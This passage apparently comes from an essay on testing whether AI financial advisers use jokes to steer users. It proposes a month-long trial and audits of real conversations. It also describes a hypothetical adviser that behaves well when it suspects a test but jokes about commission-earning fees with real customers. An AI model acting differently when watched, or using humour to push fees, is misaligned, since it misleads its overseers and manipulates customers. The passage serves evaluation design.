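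A short trial would also miss effects that build up slowly. In the month-long trial of friendlier and colder AIs, the friendly versions became less appealing over time while users grew more attached to them. To test for a similar effect on judgment, researchers could have some people use an adviser that jokes and others use a plain one for four weeks, then give everyone the same flawed recommendation without a joke. If users of the joking adviser accepted it more often, the earlier jokes would be the likely reason. But if more people stopped using the plain adviser, the two groups would no longer be comparable, so the researchers would have to follow up with those who left.

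Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and some recent ones have said they suspected they were being tested. A model that suspects a test might state the fee plainly, skip the joke and let the user leave, but not do the same with customers. Finding no suspicious jokes during testing would then be weak evidence that the product is safe.

This problem affects the incentive test much more than the trial of sound and flawed advice, because researchers choose the replies in that trial beforehand. They could make the incentive test more realistic by using the product's real instructions and ordinary requests, but a capable model may still notice that it is being tested. Companies could also check a sample of real conversations, with users' permission, and compare how often the adviser jokes when it mentions fees that earn a commission and fees that don't. The funds and customers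 would also differ between the two groups, so the comparison would be less exact than an experiment, but it would cover the jokes that customers actually see.
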